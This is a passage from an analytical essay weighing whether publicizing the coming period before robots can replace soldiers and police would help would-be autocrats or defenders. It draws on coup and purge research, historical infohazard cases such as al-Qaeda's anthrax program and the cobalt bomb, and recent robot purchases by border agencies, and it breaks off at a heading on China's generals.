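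*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. Counterbalancing the army with rival forces made coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin later expanded the research into a book, drawing on more than 2,200 sources about forces in 110 countries over fifty years. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about the book, De Bruin (2021) explained that a rival force can cause resentment in the army and so provoke the coup it was meant to prevent.

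The numbers in the example below are invented, except for the roughly 4 percent rate of coup attempts and the roughly even odds of success. In the example, a new force doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year and reduces the chance of success from 50 to 30 percent.

| Situation | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that it succeeds | Chance that the ruler falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival force | 4% | 50% | 2% |
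| New force, first year | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Same force, later years | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |

With these numbers, a new rival force puts the ruler in slightly more danger during the first year and less after that. Over five years, his chance of falling to a coup is about 7 percent with the force and about 10 percent without it. Creating one would therefore be a poor choice for a president who expected to lose office within months, and a better one for a ruler who thought he could hold on for several years until robots became more capable.

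De Bruin's result may exaggerate the danger of creating a force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* points out that De Bruin could not rule out the possibility that rulers create new forces because they already face a high risk of a coup. If a president set up a guard after hearing rumors of a plot, and the plotters then attempted the coup they had already planned, the guard would appear to have caused it.

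The kind of force may also matter. According to the same review, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but De Bruin found no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarized police. These differences are uncertain because dividing rare events into types leaves few cases of each. De Bruin's case studies include a presidential guard in Ghana among the failures and paramilitary police in Sierra Leone and Cuba among the successes.

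A ruler who openly built a robotic force would probably frighten his officers more than these rulers did. A presidential guard competes with the army for money and status, but the army remains necessary. Robots could eventually make it unnecessary, and officers would learn this from a public debate about the window. They might then react when the ruler first ordered robots, long before the robots could fight. This should discourage some rulers from buying robots openly.

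The protection might be weaker too. De Bruin found that rival forces defeat coups mainly because their members have a reason to resist, since a new regime may disband their force. Robots have no jobs to protect, so whether they would fight a coup depends on who controls them. During the window they would still need human operators, who might step aside like other soldiers. Once robots could work without those operators, they could be more reliable than any guard, and De Bruin's findings about human forces would be much less applicable.

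Even a failed coup can do great harm. De Bruin found that a rival force makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war, because it can fight the plotters. One of De Bruin's examples, cited in The Strategy Bridge, is the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless but one in 1965 led to civil war.

### Rival forces after a failed coup

If building a rival force can provoke the army, rulers should prefer to do it when the army can't respond. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, tested whether dictators do more of this, known as counterbalancing, after a failed coup. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in security forces in countries that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that didn't. Subtracting one change from the other removes trends that affected both groups, such as a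 worldwide shift toward militarized police.

Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate increase after failed coups, and used Sierra Leone and Turkey as illustrations. The method assumes that, without the coups, the countries that had them would have changed in similar ways to those that didn't. This is a strong assumption because countries where officers attempt coups differ from others in many ways.

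A failed coup frightens a ruler, because it shows that part of his army wants to remove him, but it also gives him an opportunity, because the plotters have just lost. Either the fear or the opportunity could explain the increase that Kyzym found. A warning about robots might frighten a ruler by suggesting that his officers have read it too, but it would not disarm them. If rulers mainly wait for opportunities, a warning alone should rarely be enough to make them act.

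Kyzym's finding also complicates De Bruin's. Past coups are a well-established predictor of further ones, including in Bove and Rivera's data. If rulers often create new forces after failed coups, some of the attempts that follow may belong to a series that had already begun. But rulers who wait until their officers are weak should face fewer attempts than rulers who act at a random moment. De Bruin's average could then understate the danger to a ruler who hurries because of a forecast.

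### Buying technology after unrest

The best statistical evidence on rulers buying new technology, as opposed to using older methods such as purges and palace guards, comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected data on government contracts, AI companies and social unrest across China since the early 2010s. They found that local unrest led to more government purchases of facial-recognition AI, which reduced later unrest. The buyers were local bodies such as municipal police departments, according to MIT's *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*.

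This suggests that officials buy tools of control when they feel threatened. But the threat was a protest in their own city, which they could see and had to answer for, and a forecast that machines will someday replace soldiers is much more remote. The purchases also look like ordinary policing by local officials, who had no obvious plan to extend their power beyond the law. The study is therefore suggestive evidence at best for the effect of publicity.

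It does point to one way publicity could speed up purchases without any ruler learning anything about robots. If a warning brought large crowds into the streets to demand safeguards, a frightened government could respond to the protest by buying more equipment. Defenders who worked through courts, legislatures and professional associations would be less likely to have this effect, though they might also be easier to ignore.

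Facial recognition helps police find people, but officers still have to arrest them, so its spread does not end a ruler's dependence on enforcers, though it may bring that end closer. Beraja and colleagues also found that government demand encouraged AI innovation, so the regime and the technology helped each other. If robots followed the same pattern, early purchases by a few nervous governments would give manufacturers money and experience, which would bring capable machines to other rulers sooner and shorten the window for every country.

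### Whether coups spread

One early move might also encourage others by example. Hadshar's fear of a scramble for power depends on this, as does much of the concern that publicity could set off a chain reaction. If successful coups often prompted plotters in neighboring countries to act, a single robot-assisted seizure of power could have many imitators.

Coups sometimes come in waves, but this does not prove imitation. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, distinguish three explanations. Coups may cluster because neighboring countries have similar weaknesses, such as poverty or badly paid armies. They may follow a common shock, such as a collapse in the price of a crop that several countries export. Or one coup may help cause the next, which researchers call diffusion. According to Miller and colleagues, earlier studies that found contagion used methods that could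 not separate these explanations.

They combined statistical models of how events spread between countries with extreme bounds analysis. Extreme bounds analysis involves running many versions of the same test under different assumptions, such as how quickly an event spreads, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one convenient choice.

Miller and colleagues argue that coups are unlikely to spread the way protests and transitions to democracy do. A protester who sees a huge crowd in another capital may learn that ordinary people can win, and can join a march the next day. A colonel already knows that coups are possible. He needs to know whether the officers in his own army would follow him, and he can learn little about that from a coup abroad.

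The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a forecast. A successful coup in a neighboring country is vivid and certain, while an article about robots is neither, so if the coup doesn't prompt a colonel to act, the article probably won't either. But this argument addresses only part of the worry about imitation. One government could still copy another's police robots, because buying equipment doesn't require a conspiracy. And if a warning spreads among the wider public the way a protest movement does, it might reach defenders in many countries without prompting most plotters to act, which would favor speaking openly.

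### When early moves pay

The purge data and Kyzym's results both indicate that rulers move against their armed forces when those forces have recently shown that they can't or won't resist, usually after a successful or failed coup. Publicity should therefore be most dangerous where rulers already have such an opportunity. A dictator who has just survived a coup may go much further than he otherwise would if he reads that robots are three years away. A dictator facing a united and confident army has to wait whatever he reads.

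This also affects how often a provoked move would succeed. The earlier comparison of speaking and silence used an invented figure of 25 percent. About half of past coup attempts have succeeded, but that rate is probably too high for someone who rushes because of a warning. Most past plotters chose their moment, and many others presumably gave up because no good moment came, whereas he would be acting at a time he had previously thought too dangerous. Coups are also a poor match for a sitting president who extends his own power, since he already controls the government and may need only to keep the army in its barracks.

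Nearly all of this research has that mismatch and offers the least evidence about the elected leaders who worry Forethought's researchers. The studies of purges cover only authoritarian countries, and *Purging Militaries* leaves collecting data on purges in democracies to future work. De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups in countries where norms against them are weaker than in the United States. It does not cover self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes powers that the law denies him. After Donald Trump's efforts to stay in office, De Bruin said she would now be more explicit about how far her findings apply to such cases.

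### Why the data miss publicity

To measure the effect of publicity, researchers would need to know what rulers and officers had heard about a coming change in their power, and when. These datasets record dismissals, new guards, contracts and coups, but not what people had heard, so researchers must rely on theory to explain the beliefs behind those events. They cannot use the data to distinguish a purge that a ruler had planned for years from one prompted by a newspaper report.

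Researchers could get closer by checking whether purges became more common in the months after a widely reported warning about the army's future. *Purging Militaries* gives at least the month for 920 of its 1,007 purges. But effects as small as the 1 percent in the worked comparison would be almost impossible to detect. If a warning raised an autocracy's yearly chance of a purge from 25 to 26 percent, researchers would need, by a standard calculation, about 30,000 country-years with a warning and as many without one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 116 countries in the dataset provide at most 4,756 country-years.

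A larger effect would be easier to find but still hard to interpret, because journalists and opposition leaders warn about rulers who already seem dangerous, as Aquino did in the Philippines. Purges and seizures of power would therefore be more common after warnings than without them, even if no ruler had ever changed his plans because of a warning.

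## What happened when other dangers were publicized

Records of purges and coups leave out what rulers and officers had read beforehand. For a few other dangers, people recorded what they learned from a public warning or from a sudden lack of public discussion. These cases don't involve robots, but they give some idea of how a determined reader uses published information and how much it helps him.

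### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

On November 12, 2001, the night before Kabul fell to the Northern Alliance, somebody stole two computers from al-Qaeda's central office there. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought them for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which summarized Cullison's account in *The Atlantic*, one contained nearly a thousand text documents and had been used mainly by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. The *Journal* reported that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, published at the time.

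The files included a message that al-Zawahiri sent on April 15, 1999, to Muhammad Atef, who led al-Qaeda's military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al Qaida's Anthrax Program* reprints it. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that anyone could make them from ordinary materials.

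The following month, the two men started a weapons program code-named "Yogurt" with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The microbiologist's replacement, who had only a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it in late 2001. The program had apparently not produced a usable weapon by then. The replacement then moved to Indonesia and asked a scientist there to help restart the work, but the scientist refused.

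It is less clear that warnings gave al-Qaeda the idea. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a television appearance by William Cohen, the US defense secretary, in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. But George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) describes the program as the result of a longstanding ambition.

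These accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted a terrible weapon and the warnings drew its attention to a particular kind. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Talk of robots could similarly lead a head of state who already wants to stay in office indefinitely to choose a different method of doing so.

The message is the best evidence in any of these fields that a public warning can influence someone dangerous, because al-Zawahiri was explaining himself privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens, since groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing had no reason to write about it. Researchers know about al-Zawahiri's reaction only because a thief sold a computer to a journalist, and a president who reacted to an article might leave no record of it.

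Al-Qaeda's program failed even though its leaders could learn from public sources that anthrax was dangerous. They still needed a skilled person to make it, and the people they approached were incapable or unwilling. Before robots can replace soldiers and police, a would-be autocrat has a similar problem, because knowing that machines will someday enforce his orders does not make anyone enforce them now. But a president who purges his generals and fails could lose everything, while al-Qaeda's leaders could try for a few thousand dollars and lost little when they failed.

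### How a Soviet physicist noticed the secrecy

Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, he searched foreign journals for new work on fission and found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. Flyorov concluded that physicists in those countries were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

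Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, asked other physicists in 1939 to withhold their results on fission so that Germany couldn't use them. He had limited success at first. By 1942 scientists in several countries had stopped publishing, and Flyorov could work out from their silence what they were doing.

But Flyorov's letter was only one of several ways the Soviet government could have learned about the bomb. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already called for military work on atomic energy, citing recent research papers, most of them published abroad. So open publication had alerted Soviet scientists before the later secrecy alerted Flyorov again. Spies could also have told Stalin about the Western program without Flyorov's letter. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский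 физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

Secrecy probably fails in this way when it begins after experts have started to follow a subject. If researchers who have already published on AI and coups all stopped at once, they might attract some attention, though far less than nuclear physicists did. Their silence would also hide less, because anyone can watch a humanoid robot at a trade fair and think about what else it might do, whereas outsiders could not see a chain reaction in a secret laboratory.

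Keeping quiet also requires everyone to cooperate. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) point out that 24 people may each discover a dangerous idea and keep it to themselves, only for the twenty-fifth to spread it irreversibly. If each of the 25 had a 5 percent chance of publishing, the chance of at least one publishing would be about 72 percent. They conclude that people should consult others before they publish. The same arithmetic suggests that silence is unlikely to last when an idea is simple and many people can reach it independently.

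### Szilard's warning about a doomsday bomb

Szilard later issued a public warning of his own. On February 26, 1950, shortly after President Truman ordered full-speed work on the hydrogen bomb, Szilard and three other scientists discussed the weapon on national radio (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*). He explained that builders could surround a hydrogen bomb with an element that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, and that the resulting dust would settle over the whole earth. He calculated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, in bombs arranged this way, would be enough to kill everyone. The idea became known as the cobalt bomb, after the best-known candidate for the element.

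Szilard also explained why a government might want such a weapon. A country that was losing a war could threaten to detonate its bombs and kill everybody, and no enemy would dare to advance. According to a footnote in the published transcript, the calculation needed only public information, but most leaders had presumably not done it. His warning therefore had much the same risk as an article explaining why robots would make a ruler safe from mutiny.

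The warning had a large effect on popular culture. Smith's *Doomsday Men* describes how it spread fear in the 1950s and helped inspire the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In *Scientists who met madness with reason*, a Times Higher Education reviewer thought that the idea had inspired science-fiction writers but caused everyone else only "mild concern". There is no firm evidence that any government has built or tested a cobalt bomb. After a leaked Russian slide prompted speculation about one in 2015, Geist (2016) concluded in *Would Russia's undersea "doomsday drone" carry a cobalt bomb?* that Russia was probably not pursuing such a bomb, partly because nobody could predict where the contamination would go.

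Governments heard about the cobalt bomb and left it alone, but this is weak evidence about how rulers would respond to a warning about robots, because the bomb was unattractive for reasons unrelated to publicity. According to Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*, other physicists immediately objected that winds don't blow steadily in one direction and that the amount of material needed to kill everyone would be improbably large. A cobalt bomb would also kill the people who used it, whereas robotic enforcement would help a ruler every day without destroying his country.

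The history of simpler radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, suggests that governments' interest in a weapon depends on how practical it is and how much they fear a rival's program. In *Death Dust*, Kaplan interviewed three researchers who had studied the American and Soviet programs. The idea appeared in a US government report in May 1941, almost nine years before Szilard spoke, and in a science-fiction magazine the same month. Both countries later tested such weapons but gave them up, partly because they were difficult to make and maintain and seemed less useful than nuclear and chemical weapons, and partly because neither country saw the other's program as much of a threat. Poor intelligence about the size of the Soviet program made the Americans see less need to invest in their own.

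American ignorance of a rival's work therefore seems to have slowed this arms race a little, the reverse of the scramble that Hadshar fears. This case suggests that news of a particular government's secret robot force would be more provocative than a general article about what robots might do.

Hans Bethe, another physicist on the 1950 program, made a similar distinction. He had opposed public discussion of the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision because it showed the Soviet government that Americans thought the bomb was feasible and intended to build it, which "more or less, forces them to do the same". Once Truman announced his decision, Bethe wanted the discussion to begin immediately. He feared that military plans would otherwise come to depend on the hydrogen bomb, as they already did on the atomic bomb, and that giving up the new weapon would then be almost impossible.

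Both of Bethe's arguments apply to the pre-automation window, but the second seems stronger. Writing about the window doesn't reveal any government's decision, and robots that can replace police are easier for a rival to foresee than a hydrogen bomb was in 1950. But police forces and armies could soon come to rely on particular robots and chains of command, and would then resist changing them. If defenders wait for proof that the robots work, the rules may already be settled.

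Szilard and his colleagues also met the kind of opposition that Hadshar expects. Time reported that some critics accused the alarmists of helping to frighten Americans into dangerous concessions to the Soviet Union. Many of the objections were to exaggeration rather than to the bomb itself. A warning that gave a confident date for the robots' arrival could also be criticized as exaggerated.

### Publishing dangerous biology

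Biologists have argued for decades about whether to publish results that could help someone make a weapon. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, propose that the answer depends partly on who might misuse the results. Researchers can share discoveries that are easy to make if the potential misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because those people probably know them already and defenders may benefit. But even an easy discovery can be risky to publish when there are many unsophisticated potential misusers, since many of them would never have made it themselves.

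Both sophisticated and unsophisticated people could exploit the arrival of robots. By this rule, an article is safer if its readers are heads of AI companies than if they are rulers of countries with little AI, the group Hadshar had in mind. But those rulers are less able to get robots soon, whereas an unsophisticated person with a dangerous biological recipe may need only a laboratory to use it.

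Lewis and colleagues add that a piece of information is less dangerous when the other pieces needed to use it are still missing, and most dangerous when it is the hardest piece to find. The idea that robots could replace soldiers is one of the easiest to find. The harder pieces are how to build reliable machines, control them securely and keep the army obedient until the machines arrive, and a general warning supplies none of these.

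They describe three cases in which publication was controversial:

- In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations published work on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in a similar way. Supporters replied that the paper showed vaccines alone would be insufficient and led others to look for drugs against smallpox.
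- In 2011, two teams made a dangerous bird flu virus more transmissible in experiments. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the results, and some research stopped for a time. Governments later lifted most of the restrictions and added new reviews of proposed research. People still disagree about whether the knowledge helps more in spotting dangerous natural strains or in creating new ones.
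- In 2013, researchers announced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available. This also kept most other laboratories from working on one. When the researchers shared the bacteria with other laboratories, their tests contradicted the original findings about both how new the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked.

The botulinum case is the most useful one for deciding whether to publicize the period before robots can replace soldiers and police. The researchers withheld information to protect the public, but this delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Similarly, if only a small group privately discussed forecasts of when robots will replace soldiers, officials might act on a date that outside roboticists could have shown to be much too early. Publishing the reasoning behind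 the forecasts lets critics like Lee, who expects robotics to take decades, correct a false deadline before it alarms anyone.

The mousepox and bird flu disputes are less helpful, because experts still disagree about whether publication did more good than harm. They disagree even though the results were specific and scientists could test what a virus does to a mouse. Nobody can test in a laboratory what a head of state will do after reading a forecast, so these disputes give little reason to expect experts to agree about publicizing the window.

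Lewis and colleagues also warn that trying to suppress information late can be worse than leaving it alone. When experts argue loudly about whether someone should have published a result, misusers learn which approach the experts fear most. Forethought has already published its report on AI-enabled coups, so a campaign to withdraw it would probably bring the idea to more would-be autocrats than the report did.

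### How many years early

Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that publicizing an idea a few years early can matter even if it would spread anyway, contrary to what people often conclude. In their hypothetical example, a new weapon design accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and people will rediscover it in 10 years if nobody publishes it. Publishing it now exposes the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, which raises the risk from this design by half.

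They say this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That is correct only if the 5 percent is the chance of a catastrophe from this design. If it is the design's share of the total risk, as they first describe it, the effect is much smaller. For example, a total risk of 10 percent would rise to 10.25 percent.

The same method can compare what aspirants and defenders gain from an early warning about robots. Suppose that robots will be able to replace soldiers in 15 years. Without publicity, heads of state would understand the implications in 5 years, because they have advisers, and legislators and junior officers would understand them in 12. Publicity today would give the heads of state 15 years to act instead of 10, and the defenders 15 instead of 3. These numbers are invented, but defenders gain more time than aspirants whenever aspirants would otherwise learn sooner. The extra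 years are not equally useful to both groups, because a would-be autocrat can sign a contract in an afternoon, while a legislature may take several years to pass a law.

Biological defenses are often slow too. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that people can usually patch a software weakness with some effort, but that fixing a particular biological one is often vastly harder. They add that learning about a specific threat may not change what defenders should do, since better indoor air or adaptable vaccines would help against many threats. Some protections against robotic enforcement are similarly general. Courts that can overrule a president are valuable with or without robots, and defenders can strengthen them without mentioning robots. Rules about who can command armed machines are more specific and hard to justify without explaining what the machines could do.

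### When attackers and defenders learn together

When a researcher publishes a software flaw, attackers and defenders learn about it at the same time. Attackers start writing programs to exploit it, and the software's maker starts writing a fix, which every user then has to install. The outcome depends on how much the publicity speeds up each side.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a few criminals have secretly found a flaw in software that hospitals use, and break into one hospital a week. Without publicity, the software's maker takes 40 weeks to notice and repair the flaw, so the criminals break into 40 hospitals. If a researcher publishes the flaw, many more criminals join in and together they break into 10 hospitals a week. If the hospitals finish installing the repair in 3 weeks, the total is 30, which is fewer than without publicity. If they take 5 weeks, the total is 50,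 which is more.

In this example, publicity helps if it shortens the wait for the repair by a larger factor than it increases the rate of attacks. Roughly the same rule applies to the pre-automation window. If publicity brought safeguards forward from 20 years away to 5, it would reduce the expected number of attempts to seize power before the safeguards arrived, as long as it made attempts less than four times as frequent. If it brought them forward only to 15 years, the expected number would rise if attempts became more than a third more frequent.

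The comparison with software makes publicity look better than it should, though. A criminal who breaks into one hospital cannot stop the others from installing the repair, but a would-be autocrat who takes over the constitutional court may, with that one move, stop the whole country from adopting safeguards. The cases also differ greatly in how many people are needed to do the harm. Lewis and colleagues observe that one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program, while only something like a state could use instructions for a nuclear weapon. Until robots can replace soldiers and police, a would-be autocrat is closer to the second case, because he needs many other people to cooperate.

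Security researchers can reduce the danger of publicizing a software flaw by telling the software's maker privately and publishing the flaw after the repair is ready. This is harder with robotic enforcement. The head of state is often the person best placed to write rules for military robots, and may also be the person those rules need to restrain. Defenders can still brief judges and legislators first, but they cannot privately agree on a law and put it into effect everywhere before announcing the problem.

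### Restrictions that people see coming

A public campaign for safeguards alerts would-be autocrats to both the robots and the safeguards. One way this could backfire is that restricting something can signal that it is worth having. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons were useful. Japan then developed biological weapons and used them in the Second World War.

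An international agreement against police robots that obey a single leader could draw attention to them in the same way. But the Geneva Protocol gave other countries no practical way to stop Japan's program. Some of the safeguards that Forethought proposes would be harder to ignore, because the companies that build the AI would train it to refuse unlawful orders. Such a rule could still show a ruler that obedient robots are valuable, but it would also make them harder to buy, so the danger is greatest between its announcement and the day it takes effect.

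A safeguard could also backfire by prompting people to act before it applies. For example, a landowner who hears that the government may soon protect a rare bird's habitat could cut down her trees first. Suppose the timber is worth $100,000 now and would be worth $140,000 if she waited, but nothing if the rule were adopted before she cut. If she thinks the chance of the rule is above about 29 percent, she does better by cutting now, because waiting is worth less than $100,000 on average.

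A would-be autocrat faces a similar choice, except that he may lose what he already has. Suppose that unlimited power is worth 100 to him, his lawful position is worth 50, and a failed attempt leaves him with nothing. An attempt now has a 25 percent chance of success, so it is worth 25. An attempt after the robots arrive has a 60 percent chance, so it is worth 60. If safeguards arrive first, he gives up and keeps his position. Waiting is therefore worth at least 50, whichever he expects to arrive first, so no announcement of safeguards would make him hurry.

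The answer changes for a ruler with poor prospects if he obeys the law, perhaps because prosecutors will charge him when he leaves office. If those prospects are worth only 10 and he thinks the chance of safeguards is above 70 percent, waiting is worth less than the 25 he expects from acting early. A campaign that raised his estimate from 50 to 75 percent would prompt him to act early, but the same change would not prompt the first ruler to do so. Lukashenka, Marcos and Vargas all faced the end of their terms, so they may have been more like the second ruler than the first.

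A landowner can also act more easily than a would-be autocrat. Cutting down her own trees before the rule applies is legal and almost certain to work, and nobody has to risk prison to help her. If even a small fraction of thousands of landowners do this, the rule may fail to protect much habitat. Far fewer people are able to seize a country, and most of them would need help from enforcers who could refuse.

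### Which early moves are cheap

The cases differ from one another, and from the period before robots can replace soldiers and police, in who could act on the information, how quickly defenders could respond, and the downsides of acting early.

| Case | Who could act on the information | Defenders' response | Cost of acting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's anthrax program | Groups that could recruit a specialist | Guarding dangerous strains; slow | A few thousand dollars at first |
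| Soviet atomic bomb | A few industrial states | None that could reliably stop a rival state | Very high, but with little risk of a mutiny |
| Cobalt bomb | States with hydrogen bombs | Treaties; slow | Very high, for a weapon that would kill its users |
| Software flaw | Anyone with the skills | Repair; often quick | Very low |
| Protected habitat | Every affected landowner | Applying the rule sooner | Lost growth in the timber |
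| Robots replacing enforcers | Heads of state, senior officers, leaders of AI companies | Laws and rules of command; usually years | Low for a contract, high for a purge or coup |

None of the first five cases matches the last on all three counts. Al-Qaeda's program is the closest in one respect, because a few ambitious people read a warning and still needed others to do the work. Software is the least similar, because it has many attackers, and defenders can often fix a flaw quickly.

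The last row also covers early moves with very different risks. A president who orders armed robots for the border, or fills court vacancies that are legally his to fill, is much like the landowner, because he can act lawfully, will probably succeed and loses little if the safeguards never arrive. A president who arrests his generals takes a much greater risk, which gives him a reason to wait. Publicity is therefore more likely to bring forward purchases and appointments than coups. Allies who can see the contracts may still deter such purchases, as Debs and Monteiro's research on military build-ups suggested.

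## What governments have bought, whom they have dismissed and what leaders have said

If warnings about robots mainly bring forward purchases and appointments, some of the evidence should already be public, because many governments publish contracts and few can hide the dismissal of a famous general. The dates matter most, because a purge that began before a warning can't have been a response to it, although a later one may also have had other causes.

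### What a ruler could already have read

The idea that a ruler could use machines in place of reluctant soldiers has been public since at least November 2012. That month, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. In a press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that autocrats could direct these weapons against their own people, and that machines would lack the compassion that sometimes stops people from killing civilians. International Business Times reported the organization's warning that authoritarian leaders could use the weapons to subjugate a population without fear of revolt.

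Until then, Goose writes in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, few people outside a small community of soldiers, scientists, ethicists and lawyers knew much about the subject. Attention then grew quickly. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists three more of its reports from the next 18 months, ending with one on human rights in May 2014. Governments held their first United Nations meeting on these weapons in Geneva that month, so foreign ministries had probably heard the argument by then. By the time Human Rights Watch expanded its 2014 report, the campaign it had helped found included 270 groups.

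Forethought's April 2025 report extended the argument from soldiers to civil servants and other workers. Davidson then explained the argument to wider audiences, including on the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025) in July and on AXRP in August. By March 2026, a robot maker was promoting its machines in Time magazine as substitutes for soldiers.

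The long history of warnings suggests that any ruler with competent advisers has probably thought of the window already, which strengthens the case for speaking openly. But rulers may not have read the warnings, and the early ones gave them no reason to hurry. In 2012 nobody could buy a robot that did a police officer's job, and Human Rights Watch was not describing a window that would soon close. If few rulers reacted to *Losing Humanity*, we could infer little from that about how they would react to a confident prediction of when the window will close.

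### Robots for border and immigration forces

On September 25, 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ordered $1,304,296 worth of robot dogs and accessories. Wriston and Chapin (2026) found the order in a federal contract record and reported it in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*. The robots are a customized version of Boston Dynamics' Spot, with cameras for remote driving and sensors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

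Some details of the order look suspicious. ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs made the purchase without seeking competing bids or posting it on the government's website for contract opportunities. Wriston and Chapin add that it is unclear why a tactical office needs the full detection package, since other agencies do most of the work of finding nuclear material.

But the government had disclosed the plan a month earlier. *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026) reported that ICE expected to spend between $1 million and $2 million, again without competitive bidding, and to have the robots delivered to Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia. *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (Cox, 2026) reported that the stated purpose was "officer safety". The planned uses included checking for dangerous gas, examining unexploded bombs and suspicious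 packages, and exploring tunnels. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots.

A robot that checks a tunnel for gas makes an agent's job safer, but ICE still needs agents to make the arrests. The order is also small. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a sale by the company Asylon that was about 13 times as large, and even that would be a tiny purchase for a national police force.

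Humanoid robots for the US border are still only a proposal. Foundation, the American maker of a humanoid called Phantom, has shown its technology to officials at the Department of Homeland Security. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the company was talking to almost every national security body and starting to negotiate contracts. He wants Phantom to patrol rough ground and alert human agents to possible crossings. The department said it had no contracts, pilots or other agreements with Foundation, according to *Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches* (Picasso, 2026). The headline of *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence. Wilkins notes that even the best humanoids still have short battery life, clumsy hands and severe trouble getting around.

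China has bought far more humanoids, but mostly not for its police. In November 2025, the Shenzhen company UBTech won a 264 million yuan ($37 million) contract in Fangchenggang, a city in Guangxi, a region bordering Vietnam. ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, described robots that would guide travelers at border checkpoints, manage crowds and help with patrols. KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* instead described a center for collecting robot data and testing humanoids, along with an AI education project. Both descriptions could be accurate if the center is the buyer and the border trial is one of its projects. But someone who read only ForkLog would probably overestimate how much of the money was for border security.

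UBTech's other large orders that autumn had similar purposes. TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025) reported a 126 million yuan contract for another data collection and testing center in Guangxi, and UBTech announced a 159 million yuan contract for a center in Zigong. These centers record robots doing physical tasks so that developers can train better ones. They don't give a ruler a police force, though they could eventually shorten the window by improving robots in general.

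UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan, according to *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), published on a Shenzhen government website. That is an average of about 760,000 yuan ($109,000) each. At that price, the whole Fangchenggang contract would pay for about 350 robots, but the number is probably lower because the contract also covers a center and an education project. If the robots could do a soldier's work, UBTech's full-size sales for the year would amount to roughly one large army battalion.

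None of these purchases supplies armed robots for internal security. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman, but officers drove it by remote control, so the decision still depended on people who could have refused.

### China's generals

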